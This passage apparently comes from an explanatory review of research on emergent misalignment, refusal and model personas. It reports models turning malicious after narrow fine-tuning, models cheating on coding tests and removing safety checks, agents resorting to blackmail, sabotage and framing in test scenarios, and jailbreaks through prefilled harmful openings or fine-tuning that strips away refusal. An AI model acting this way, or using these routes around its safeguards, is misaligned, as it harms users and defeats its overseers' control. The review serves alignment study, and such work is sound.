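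The base-model result is harder to interpret than the others. After fine-tuning, the base model answered every question with code, so the researchers had to place their questions inside a small web application. One answer was a line of code that would display the message "join my cult", which is both insecure and malicious. The base model gave misaligned answers more often than the post-trained version under the same conditions. Betley and colleagues warn against relying on the exact figures, but if the difference is real, post-training offers some protection.

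Wang and colleagues ran a related test on the helpful-only version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had never trained to refuse. After fine-tuning on incorrect advice, it became about as malicious as the ordinary version, so safety training made little difference. However, the helpful-only model already scored 7% for misalignment before this fine-tuning. In about half of the misaligned answers, it recommended suicide to a user who had asked an innocent question about a problem in their life.

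The restraint view predicts malice from a model trained without refusals, but OpenAI had also trained this one to answer requests for cruel insults and instructions for self-harm. Nearly all of the bad answers were of those kinds or gave reckless instructions for dangerous activities, and Wang and colleagues think the model had probably generalized from that training. The restraint view may still be partly right, but these answers were much narrower than the malice that bad advice produced.

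### The toxic persona

Wang and colleagues also looked for what had changed inside the misaligned models. They first widened the training data to cover health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, math and science. For each subject, GPT-4o wrote correct answers, obviously wrong answers and subtly wrong answers. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, and the correct ones did not. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, perhaps partly because models trained on obvious errors tended to give absurd or satirical answers, which the researchers counted as incoherent.

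The researchers then compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, a method they call model diffing. They gave both versions the same 44 prompts and used a sparse autoencoder to measure the average activity of each latent. They ranked the latents by how much this average increased after fine-tuning and kept the top 1,000.

A latent can become more active without affecting behavior, so the researchers next tested the latents by steering. They added each of the 1,000 latents to the original GPT-4o to see which ones made it malicious. They adjusted the strength so that no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent, then selected the ten latents with the strongest effects. They also subtracted these latents from the misaligned models to see whether the models became less malicious. After these tests, they read the passages that activated each latent to work out what it represented.

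The latent with the most influence over misalignment, named "toxic persona", responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters. In one passage OpenAI published, two German airmen in the Second World War laugh about firing on a crowd. In another, a character in fan fiction schemes to force a wizard into marriage. The latent is also very active on jailbreaks that tell a chatbot to play an unusual character. Several of the other nine latents respond to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

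Adding the toxic persona latent made the original GPT-4o answer like a cartoon villain. Subtracting it reduced malice in the fine-tuned models, almost eliminating it in the one trained on insecure code but having less effect on the one trained on bad legal advice. The latent's activity also increased more in every misaligned model in the comparison than in any aligned one. This activity rose noticeably even when only 5% of the training answers were bad, though models trained on that mix still scored 0% on the misalignment test.

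This is good evidence that the latent helps cause the malice, because fine-tuning had raised its activity without any steering, and lowering it removed much of the effect. It is probably not the only cause. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some other features become weaker in misaligned models, and that strengthening them can reverse the misalignment.

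In these experiments the model had malicious or mistaken text to imitate, so Wang and colleagues tried reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives only a score. They rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for inaccurate answers or insecure code, and it too became broadly misaligned. A score carries far less information than thousands of written answers, which suggests that the training drew on something already in the model. In its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, the retrained model sometimes described itself as a different character, such as a "bad boy", while the original o3-mini often mentioned that it was ChatGPT.

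Other kinds of bad training had different effects. Models that learned to cheat on programming tests scored 0% for broad malice but became more deceptive and more willing to remove safety checks. In the GPT-4o version, latents for deception and for descriptions of crimes had more influence on some of these behaviors. Each training set seems to bring out traits that match it, which makes sense if models learned those traits from different kinds of people and stories.

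About 120 examples of secure code were also enough to almost eliminate the malice from the model that had trained on 6,000 insecure ones. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, even though the original training had nothing to do with health. Secure code doesn't teach a model to decline requests, so the repair is easier to explain as a return to the model's usual character than as a restored habit of refusal.

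### Tracing individual answers

Model diffing requires a version of the model without the harmful behavior for comparison, and the latents that change most are not always the ones that cause the behavior. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, avoided both problems by studying one model at a time. They took a model trained on inaccurate health information and collected 35 pairs of answers, each with a good and a bad answer to the same prompt. They then estimated how much each latent had raised the probability of the bad answer relative to the good one.

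The estimate multiplies how far a latent is above its average activity by how strongly that activity affects the probability of an answer. Suppose a latent is 2 units above average, and each unit raises the log probability of the bad answer by 0.3 and that of the good answer by 0.1. Its score is 2 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.4. A latent that could have had a large effect but stayed at its average level scores zero, so the method comes closer than steering to measuring what the model relied on for a particular answer. However, it assumes that the effect is proportional to the latent's distance from its average, which is sometimes a poor approximation.

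Dupre la Tour and Mossing checked the estimates by steering. The 100 latents ranked highest by the estimates included more that could increase or reduce misalignment than the top 100 from model diffing. They then repeated this on a model that instead tended to endorse users' beliefs when it shouldn't. The same latent ranked first in both cases. Adding it to a model with neither fault increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable agreement by 40%.

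They named this latent "provocative". Much of the text that activates it is long, emotional political argument, which a model could clearly have learned from the internet. But angry political writing is not necessarily malicious, and the latent may represent a tone more than a character. This is still consistent with the learned-content view, since models learn tones from text too. However, it means "a malicious character takes over" is too simple a description of what happens.

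### Which documents the features come from

OpenAI concluded that GPT-4o had learned its toxic persona from text describing bad behavior. The passages that activate the latent make this plausible, but they don't prove it. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) examined the connection more closely in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They fine-tuned four models with public weights on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security, after which 17% to 35% of the models' answers to test questions were misaligned. Steering a single feature had a larger effect in one model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, raising the rate to 62%. Steering randomly chosen features from the same list almost never caused coherent malice.

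The developers of these models have not published their pretraining data, so Vetter and colleagues used a million web pages from the open collection behind the Olmo 3 models as a substitute. For each of 23 malice-inducing features, they looked at the 1,000 pages with the highest average activity. Some features responded to fictional villains, often on fan sites, or to accounts of domination and abuse. Others responded to sarcasm and mockery on almost any subject. Many of the pages were blogs and opinion pieces about politics or morality. If pages like these produced the features, removing only dangerous instructions from the training data would leave most of the source in place.

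The next experiment's result fits the learned-content view less easily. Vetter and colleagues selected 1,000 pages for each of three features, had a language model write a suitable question for each page, and trained models to give the lightly cleaned page as the answer. This produced little misalignment. The highest rate was 4.6%, and in that case 32% of the answers were incoherent. But when GPT-4o-mini wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same pages, misalignment rose to about 10%, with fewer than 10% of answers incoherent. These synthetic examples also produced misalignment when the pages had come from a different model's feature.

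Wang and colleagues had seen something similar with human-written data, including vulnerable code from real projects and wrong answers to math problems. GPT-4o became misaligned only as it became incoherent, and bad data had only a slightly larger effect than good data. When they stopped training before the answers became too incoherent, misalignment was below 1%.

Part of the effect of the synthetic examples came from their form. Vetter and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write examples based on randomly chosen pages, and these also caused some misalignment. In Gemma 3, the misalignment rate was 4.0% with random pages and 10.4% with the selected ones, so the subject matter accounted for most of the effect. In Gemma 2, the rates were 3.8% and 6.3%, so more than half of the effect appeared without selecting for villains. Across the models, the selected pages still made misalignment significantly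 more likely than the random ones did.

Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant's role. This would explain why text about villains fails to bring out a villain persona that supposedly came from such text. A fan page about a tyrant adds information about tyrants, which the model already has, but a harmful answer in the assistant's own voice is evidence about the assistant. Vetter and colleagues could not tell whether the question-and-answer format or the style of machine-written text was what mattered.

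*Story Imprinting* (2026) shows that an assistant can pick up harmful behavior from a human character in the stories it is trained to tell, even if it never gives harmful advice itself during training. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 machine-written stories about one person helping another. In 100 of the stories, or 1.7%, the person receiving help turns rude and the helper responds with subtly harmful advice. The resulting model gave harmful advice in 16% of test conversations where the user insulted it and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories did so in 0.9% of the rude conversations.

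The characters in *Story Imprinting* had more influence when they resembled the assistant. Models copied the odd habits of polite, helpful characters more often than those of dismissive ones. This may partly explain why villains from the web had so little effect in the other experiment, since they have little in common with a helpful chatbot. But these stories were also machine-written, so the question about human-written text remains open.

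### Whether fine-tuning teaches malice or selects it

An obvious objection is that 6,000 coding examples can't have taught a model to admire Nazis, because none of them mention Nazis. The objection is stronger if just 120 examples can reverse the change, because fine-tuning then seems to have selected malice from what the model could already do. Someone who holds the restraint view might say this supports their claim that the capacity for harm was there all along.

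However, whatever is selected must first be learned in training. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for when this happens, using saved versions of the smaller Olmo 3 model from different stages of pretraining. At each stage, they had the model continue descriptions of an evil character and a harmless one, then took the difference between the average activations as a direction for "evil". They found a working direction within the first 0.22% of pretraining. It may exist earlier, but the method fails on models that cannot yet write coherent text.

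Adding this early direction to the finished chatbot made its answers more evil, so post-training had not replaced it with something new. The direction still changed considerably as pretraining continued. Its cosine similarity with the final version was only about 0.3 at first (1 means two directions are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated). The early direction was therefore a rough representation of malice that later text refined. Post-training weakened the trait, mostly during direct preference optimization, but did not remove it.

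Some evidence also suggests that a model's state before fine-tuning influences which questions will get misaligned answers. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded how models represented each test question before any harmful training. Those activations could predict how misaligned the answers would be afterward.

This reply works, but it makes the learned-content view less distinctive, since the restraint view also has to trace a model's capacity for harm to pretraining. The two views still disagree about the malicious characters in an ordinary chatbot. On the restraint view, the model would tend to act as these characters if safety training didn't suppress them. On the learned-content view, the model can write them but has no tendency to act as them, much as a novelist can write a convincing murderer without suppressing an urge to kill. The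 models that lost their refusals without becoming malicious are some evidence for the learned-content view.

A stronger test would be to remove villains, cruelty and bitter sarcasm from the pretraining data, train a new model on the rest, then fine-tune it on insecure code. If malice comes from characters in the pretraining data, the effect should shrink or disappear. Vetter and colleagues say that filtering or adding such documents would be the direct test, but they lacked the resources to run it. They have shown which documents activate the features, but different documents may have created them. Experiments that vary how pretraining data describe AI come closer to this test, though they cover only one kind of character.

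### Whether the malice belongs to a character

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, accept that the behavior comes from training data but doubt that an evil persona explains it. They used the original model's activations to measure how close each of 822 test prompts was to the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, the closest prompts drew the most evil answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and how evil the answers were was −0.73, where −1 would mean that answers always became less evil as distance grew. They first averaged the prompts in small groups, which tends to make a correlation look stronger, but the pattern appeared in every combination.

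The format of the data also affected misalignment. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%, although the content was the same. Betley and colleagues had similarly found more malicious answers when their questions were formatted like the training examples. These effects are hard to explain by a cruel character, which would presumably show in any format.

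Li and colleagues found only partial support for the idea that one persona lies behind all emergent misalignment. If it did, models trained on different bad data should also change in similar ways internally. In an Olmo model, the directions for misalignment from bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical direction from a model trained on bad medical advice reduced its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction instead raised it to 15.3%.

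Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with models that were only instructed to be evil. In the instructed models, evil had almost no relationship on average with distance from the training data, which they take as evidence that the two conditions are fundamentally different. But the results varied a lot between models. In Olmo, the correlation was about the same for both conditions (−0.66 for the evil instruction and −0.65 for fine-tuning), while in Gemma 3 the two correlations had opposite signs.

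These results are a serious problem for the idea that a single villain takes over the model. They count much less against the broader claim that harmful behavior is learned, since learned behavior usually spreads to similar situations and fades in unfamiliar ones. They are also compatible with the model having several characters or traits, each of which suits some training data better than others. Wang and colleagues found that different bad datasets activated different mixtures of latents in GPT-4o, although the toxic persona latent became more active in all the misaligned models.

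In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente suggest instead that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to tell characters apart and play them consistently. To test this, they have models answer a questionnaire about moral values while playing various characters, then measure how much the answers differ between characters and how much they vary within each one. If they are right, a misaligned model should be worse at playing both a kind nurse and a helpful assistant, and its malice would be partly a sign of this damage.

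## The case that harmful behavior is a failure of restraint

A model that can explain how a medicine works can usually explain how to poison someone with it. Programming and persuasion skills can be misused in much the same way, so every capable model can do some harm. On the restraint view, models usually don't because post-training adds a habit of refusing. Proponents argue that this habit is limited compared with everything the model learned before, and that harm happens whenever it fails, without any other special cause.

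Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, argue that a model can carry out a malicious request only if it already has the necessary knowledge and reasoning ability. Safety training therefore teaches the model to choose between answering and refusing, and gives it a few stock phrases for refusing, but teaches it little about the subject of the request. If so, refusal might depend on a small part of the model, and Li and Kim found some evidence that it does. In the chat version of Meta's Llama 2, about 1.3% of the units they examined mattered a lot for safety and very little for other tasks. They also found that models kept refusing through later fine-tuning if certain safety-critical units stayed fixed.

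### Fine-tuning as a wrapper

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) had already tested a more general version of this idea on artificial tasks. They trained small models from scratch so that they would know which abilities each one had. One model learned to count letters in a string, mostly the letter a. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count b, on strings that always contained exactly one more b than a. The model tended to keep counting a and add one, rather than learn to count b.

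Jain and colleagues call a small addition like this a "wrapper". After fine-tuning, the model seemed to have lost its ability to report the number of a's, but pruning just 5 to 15 neurons restored much of it.

Researchers trained models on simple children's stories, then fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists. Afterward, one model included twists in 12% of its stories, the same rate as a model that had seen no twists in pretraining. The researchers then trained both models to write twists. After 30 training steps, the first model used them in 56% of its stories and the second in 31%. The first model had apparently kept an ability to write twists that did not show in its behavior after fine-tuning.

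Training a model to write children's stories without a twist is very different from training it to refuse to help with a weapon. Fine-tuning at a higher learning rate, which changes the weights more at each step, also sometimes altered the original ability. The experiments show that training can hide an ability without removing it, but not that safety training always works this way.

### Toxicity that remains after preference training

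Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for a similar pattern in GPT-2 medium, an OpenAI model from 2019. They trained a probe to recognize toxic comments and used it to find 128 components that push the model toward toxic words, one of which promotes words such as "idiots" and "stupid". They then trained the model with direct preference optimization on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations of Wikipedia sentences. On 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke extremely toxic text, the model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

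The toxic components hardly changed, and weights throughout the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their original values. But many tiny changes together shifted the model's activations so that they triggered the toxic components less strongly. When Lee and colleagues made seven of these components easier to trigger, the toxicity score rose to 0.458, about what it was before the training. They concluded that the training had bypassed the capacity for toxicity without erasing it.

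Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), a team that included Lee, later corrected part of this account in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* They took models from before preference training and gave only the toxic neurons the activity they would have afterward. This produced at most 24% of the full reduction in toxicity in GPT-2, and between 2.5% and 16.5% in three newer models. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons in the same type of layer. Only slightly more than half of these neurons moved the model away from toxicity, and the others partly canceled their effect.

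Lee and colleagues' main conclusion still holds after the correction, since the weights of the newer models also barely changed. However, the correction makes it misleading to picture restraint as a separate "layer" in front of the toxic machinery. In these models, restraint consisted of slight adjustments to nearly all of that machinery, some of which promoted the opposite of toxic language.

### Refusals that are only a few words deep

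Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, studied how safety training affects different parts of a model's answer. They gave 330 harmful requests to the base and chat versions of Llama 2 and Google's Gemma. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, and the chat version to 0%. For Gemma, the figures were 85.4% and 2.1%.

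The researchers then made the base models start every answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". Harmful answers fell to 2.1% for Llama 2 and 1.0% for Gemma, even though these models had received no safety training. They had learned in pretraining that a refusal usually follows an apology like this. Safety training can therefore get a model to pass ordinary safety tests by changing little more than the first few words of its answers.

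Qi and colleagues found signs that it had done so. They compared how the base and chat versions of each model predicted harmful answers token by token. The predictions differed most over the first few tokens and were much closer after that. When the researchers supplied the opening of a harmful answer, the chat models often continued it. The rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to more than 50% as the opening grew longer, which helps explain why some jailbreaks work.

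The training examples are a likely reason that safety training mainly affects the start of an answer. People who write sample refusals refuse immediately, rather than giving half the instructions and then stopping. When Qi and colleagues added examples that begin harmfully and turn into refusals, safety training had more effect on later parts of the answer, and the model better resisted several kinds of attack.

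Newer methods also work beyond the start of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe text about three times as much as standard preference training, including well into the answer. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), models' internal signs of recognizing harm became clearer as a harmful answer went on. Shallow refusal therefore seems to result from how developers trained these models rather than from a limit on what models can learn.

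### Harmless fine-tuning that weakens refusal

Jain and colleagues warned that companies might accidentally remove a safety wrapper when they fine-tune a model for an unrelated task. A month earlier, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) had reported a similar loss of safety in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the Llama 2 chat model on Alpaca, a popular dataset of ordinary instructions and answers. Then they gave the models 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate how harmful the answers were. The share of answers with the worst rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2.

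This result fits a general loss of restraint better than Sutherland's theory, although malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently more affected than other subjects. Qi and colleagues suggest that the original safety training may have covered some subjects better than others.

Fine-tuning may also make answering a habit, in which case adding refusals to the data should help. When Qi and colleagues mixed 250 to 1,000 safety examples into the Alpaca data for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate of harmful answers fell from 31.8% to between 19.7% and 22.1%, still far above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning.

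Benign fine-tuning can also weaken refusal in newer models. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open models released in 2024 and 2025. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points. One version of Mistral's Ministral 8B answered 91.7% of harmful requests, up from 24.3% before fine-tuning.

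The kind of data made a large difference. In their main experiment, Cao and colleagues fine-tuned seven models three times on each of five datasets, with 1,600 examples per run. Refusal weakened by at least 10 points in all 21 runs with Alpaca, in 18 with Dolly (another set of general instructions) and in 15 with coding instructions. It weakened that much in only three runs with math word problems, all on the same model, and in none with medical exam questions.

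A simple habit of answering can't explain this difference, because the math and medical examples always end with an answer too. Perhaps the habit carries over mainly to requests that resemble the training examples. A request for a scam email looks more like an instruction to write a cover letter than like a math problem.

Qi and colleagues suggested that models might be forgetting their safety training. Cao and colleagues found that fine-tuned models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, whatever else they forgot. Probes trained on the original models separated the two kinds of test request almost perfectly in all 138 fine-tuned versions, when applied at the end of the request. As the restraint view would predict, the fine-tuned models refused less often even though they still recognized harm.

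Developers can't easily prevent this by screening the data. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes that as few as 100 harmless examples can badly damage safety, and that these contain nothing for toxicity detectors to find. How far the problem extends to the most advanced models is less certain, because the largest model Cao and colleagues tested had only 32 billion parameters. They also relied on language models to grade the answers, though two graders from different developers agreed 98.7% of the time in most of the experiments. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) examines whether such automatic graders remain reliable after fine-tuning in different languages, and cites evidence that the effect of fine-tuning on safety varies by language.

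### Drift back toward pretraining

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer a general explanation for why safety training wears off. They found that further fine-tuning tends to return models to how they behaved after pretraining. They call this tendency "elasticity" and report that it is stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining data.

Ji and colleagues' explanation treats a model as a way of compressing its training data. Because the model's capacity is limited, training on new data makes it fit older data less well. This loss of fit is roughly inversely proportional to the size of the older dataset. If pretraining used 1,000 times as much data as safety training, further training would reduce the model's fit to the safety data about 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs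 joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

The mathematics relies on strong simplifications, such as treating the model as though it had learned from all the datasets together, when real models learn from them in order. Dataset size also can't be the whole explanation, because Cao and colleagues used the same number of examples from each dataset, yet Alpaca weakened refusal in every model and the medical questions weakened it in none. Model size didn't have the expected effect either, at least in one family. After the same fine-tuning on general and coding instructions, the 8-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 answered 23% to 34% of harmful requests, while the 32-billion-parameter version answered 13% to 22%. That experiment didn't measure elasticity directly, but it gives little reason to expect larger models to lose their refusals more easily.

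Elasticity also isn't specific to harm. If a developer trained a polite model to be rude, the theory implies that further training would tend to undo the rudeness. Wang and colleagues repaired malicious models with about 120 good examples, which suggests that bad behavior from fine-tuning can be as easy to undo as good behavior. The theory therefore supports the claim that safety training is easy to undo, but not the claim that harm is a model's natural state.

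### The refusal direction and what it measures

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that a single direction in each model's internal activity largely governed whether it refused. Changing the activity along this direction could make a model answer harmful requests or refuse harmless ones. For example, one model refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Models that had stopped refusing still did about as well as before on most tests of knowledge and reasoning, which fits the idea that restraint is separate from the abilities it holds back.

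Later work found that more than one direction can control refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions that control refusal while changing answers to harmless requests as little as possible. They found regions of up to five dimensions in which every direction affects refusal. They also found independent directions, meaning that changing a model's activity along one doesn't change its activity along another. Directions at right angles aren't always independent, because later layers can mix their effects.

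These results are evidence against a single switch, but weaker evidence against a general restraint. Each direction affected refusal across a mixed set of harmful requests. Wollschläger and colleagues had found several ways for a model to refuse, rather than separate restraints for topics such as weapons and fraud.

Another dispute is about what a refusal direction represents. In one informal test on small models, turning a command into a statement changed a request's position along such a direction far more than replacing "bomb" with "candle" did. That would mean the direction tracks phrasing more than danger. However, the direction in that test came from comparing stock phrases of refusal and agreement. Arditi and colleagues compared harmful instructions with harmless ones, so the difference between commands and statements should affect their direction much less.

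How harmful a request looks still seems to matter. Cao and colleagues also applied probes at the last token before the answer, where refusal directions usually come from. In the original models, these probes flagged 47% to 83% of a set of harmless requests that only look harmful, while probes at the end of the request flagged 1% to 6%. The activity just before an answer probably reflects an inclination to refuse more than a judgment of danger.

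Measuring a model's inclination to refuse can avoid the circularity that Akers saw in self-control theory. Cao and colleagues measured this inclination before the model had written anything. In the fine-tuned models, it was usually weaker for the harmful requests that a model went on to answer than for those it refused. Given one request of each kind, the measure identified the answered one 70% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. The same measure taken before fine-tuning did little better than chance. Cao and colleagues don't claim that the change in this measure causes the harmful answers, but Arditi and colleagues' experiments make a causal role plausible.

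### What a model without appetites has to restrain

Self-control theory assumes that people want to commit crimes. A language model has no appetites, so it is hard to see what desire its refusals would restrain.

A defender of the restraint view can reply that a harmful request gives a model a motive as well as an opportunity, whereas an open car window gives a thief only an opportunity. The model contributes only its tendency to continue text, which post-training develops into a tendency to do what users ask. On this account, refusal restrains the model's helpfulness rather than any malice.

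The base models in Qi and colleagues' 2024 experiment support this reply. They answered most of the harmful requests without any training that encouraged harm, so they seem to give harmful help by default. Further evidence comes from 2023, when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples that contained nothing toxic but presented the model as a completely obedient agent. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to 87.3%, about as high as after fine-tuning on ten openly harmful examples (88.8%). Strengthening the tendency to obey was enough to overcome the refusals. But the examples also gave the model a new identity, which the researchers kept in place during the tests, so the learned-character view can explain the result too.

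The reply also works for some other kinds of harm. The prompts that made GPT-2 toxic were often the first half of an insult, which the model only had to finish. An agent that breaks a rule to complete a task gets its goal from the task. In both cases, the input provides a direction and the model has too little restraint to stop.

The restraint view doesn't explain unprompted malice. If a user asks for ways to make money quickly and the model suggests robbing a bank, the user hasn't supplied the criminal motive. A defender of the view could attribute the motive to criminals the model read about in pretraining, but that would concede that the harmful behavior is learned content.

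## The case that restraint is itself learned as part of a character

On the learned-character view, post-training teaches a language model to write as an assistant with many traits, and one of them is unwillingness to help with harm. The model's restraint is like that of a pharmacist who turns away a forged prescription because she is careful. A pharmacist who refuses only because the shop's computer has locked the order will hand over the pills if the lock fails. The careful pharmacist's caution doesn't depend on a lock, and it also shows when she double-checks doses or warns customers about alcohol.

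On this view, learning and restraint are compatible explanations, because the model learned restraint along with the rest of the assistant's character, much as people learn moral rules in situational action theory. If the view is right, restraint should strengthen or weaken together with the assistant's other traits, whereas a separate barrier could fail without changing them.

### Training examples as evidence about a character

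In their persona selection model, Marks and colleagues distinguish the language model, which produces the text, from the Assistant, a character in that text. In a strict version of the idea, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is.

Suppose a model's predictions give a 99% chance that the Assistant is a conscientious adviser and a 1% chance that it is a saboteur. The adviser would give a dangerous answer about car brakes 1% of the time, and the saboteur 50% of the time. After one such answer in training, the probability that the Assistant is a saboteur rises to (0.01 × 0.5) ÷ (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01), or about 34%. A second dangerous answer raises it to 96%. The probability of the adviser falls by the same amount each time. Real training shifts a model in the same direction, but far less with each example. Good answers reverse the shift, which is consistent with how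 few good examples were needed to repair the malicious models.

Marks and colleagues think it goes somewhat too far to say, as the strict version does, that post-training only chooses among existing characters, because post-trained models contain a few features that base models lack.

### The Assistant's place among other characters

If the Assistant is one character among many, researchers should be able to locate it among the others. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (*The Assistant Axis*, 2026) had three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters play 275 roles, including consultant, jester and ghost. For each role, the models answered 240 questions under five prompts. The researchers kept the answers in which a model actually played the role and averaged its activations. This average gave each role a position in the model's internal space.

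In all three models, the roles differed most along a line from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to professional ones, such as reviewers and consultants. The default Assistant was almost at the professional end. Lu and colleagues defined the "Assistant Axis" as the Assistant's average activations minus the average for all the other roles.

The researchers tested the axis with prompts that told the models to play characters likely to help with harm. The models gave harmful answers to between 65% and 89% of these prompts, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they received the harmful questions alone. Steering the models toward the Assistant greatly reduced the harmful answers, usually by making the models answer harmlessly. Refusals increased only slightly, and only in some models. For example, when Llama played an eco-extremist, it recommended vandalism and cyberattacks against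 polluting businesses before steering, and boycotts and reports to regulators afterward. This looks more like a change of character than a barrier, which would have blocked the answer.

When Lu and colleagues added the axis to two base models and had them complete the phrase "My job is to", the models more often described supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant. Post-training therefore seems to have built the Assistant partly from helpful people in the pretraining data.

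### How conversations pull a model out of character

Lu and colleagues tested whether models stay in character by having other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed near the Assistant end when they helped with coding and writing, but drifted away from it when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. In one conversation, Llama ended up encouraging a distressed simulated user who talked of leaving the world behind.

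This gives a third possible explanation for why safeguards fail in long conversations. OpenAI has attributed those failures to its safety training degrading. The content of a user's latest message predicted more than half of the variation in where the model's next answer fell on the axis, but only about a tenth of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. Drift in long conversations may therefore come more from what users say than from the conversations' length. But Lu and colleagues used simulated users, and a real person who confides in a chatbot for months may behave differently.

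They also tried to prevent drift by setting a minimum value along the axis. With a minimum of 3, the method adds 2 units of the Assistant direction to activations at 1 and leaves activations at 5 unchanged. In the two models they tested, the best settings cut harmful answers to the role-playing prompts by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of knowledge, math, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. With the minimum in place, Qwen still agreed to play a broker of inside information, but it refused the unethical requests that followed or suggested legal alternatives. Apparently, a model can take on another role and keep some of the Assistant's restraint.

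Lu and colleagues note that none of their models was among the most advanced or used step-by-step reasoning. They also doubt that a single line can capture the whole Assistant.

### Features that weaken when a model turns malicious

OpenAI's researchers had found the toxic persona latent by looking for latents that became more active in malicious models. In December 2025, they reported on the 1,000 latents whose activity fell most after fine-tuning on bad advice. They strengthened each one in the misaligned models to see whether good behavior returned.

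Seven of the ten most effective latents respond to advice, explanations or answers in question-and-answer text. The others respond to sad news, official announcements and formal documents. None of the ten labels mentions refusal. Judging by these labels, the main thing the malicious models had lost was the manner of someone giving sensible advice.

The latent that fell most was also the best at repairing the models. Strengthening it brought misaligned answers below 1% in every misaligned model, and fewer than 1% of answers were incoherent. The other nine latents all made the models less coherent. OpenAI named the most effective one the "assistant persona" latent, partly because no other latent is as active on the marker that opens each of the assistant's turns. Strengthening it makes answers clear, neutral and practical, while weakening it makes them whimsical and abstract.

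Persona latents such as the toxic one can push a model toward malice or away from it. But for many of the latents that best restore good behavior in a misaligned model, subtracting them from the original GPT-4o does little to make it malicious. OpenAI therefore describes the first kind as drivers of misalignment and the second as protective.

This asymmetry is hard to explain if a restraint always holds back malice, because weakening the restraint should then release the malice. On the learned-character view, a model that stops writing as the Assistant must write as someone else, and that character may be harmless. Lu and colleagues found that angels and demons are about equally far from the Assistant, but models playing demons gave more harmful answers. Another possible explanation for the asymmetry is that OpenAI weakened the latents one at a time, and the remaining protective latents made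 up for the weakened one.

OpenAI speculates that a model always suppresses its default persona when it learns a new one, as the saboteur arithmetic would suggest, but so far it has shown this only for malicious personas. Its test measured malicious answers to innocent questions, so the repair doesn't show that the same latent also controls whether a model refuses a dangerous request.

### Teaching reasons as well as behavior

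If restraint is part of a character, teaching a model what the character cares about should produce more restraint than showing it only what the character does. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. They put Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an agent, in fictional situations where it could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It did so in 22% of cases on average.

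Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced the rate of misbehavior only to 15%. The researchers then trained it on new examples in which the AI also resisted but was more likely to discuss its ethical reasons, and the rate fell to about 3%. Because the AI resisted in both sets, something other than the action must explain the difference. The most likely cause is the discussion of reasons, though the instructions used to generate the second set may have improved the answers in other ways. The results were similar when every dataset had 8,000 examples.

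A very different dataset, in which Claude gives thoughtful advice to users facing ethical dilemmas, worked even better for its size. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice reduced misconduct as much as training on 85 million tokens of the resisted temptations, to about 1%. The model trained on the advice also behaved better on a broader set of tests. Learning to advise other people well had improved its behavior when it faced temptation itself. A habit of declining certain offers would not obviously transfer in this way, but a character's values might.

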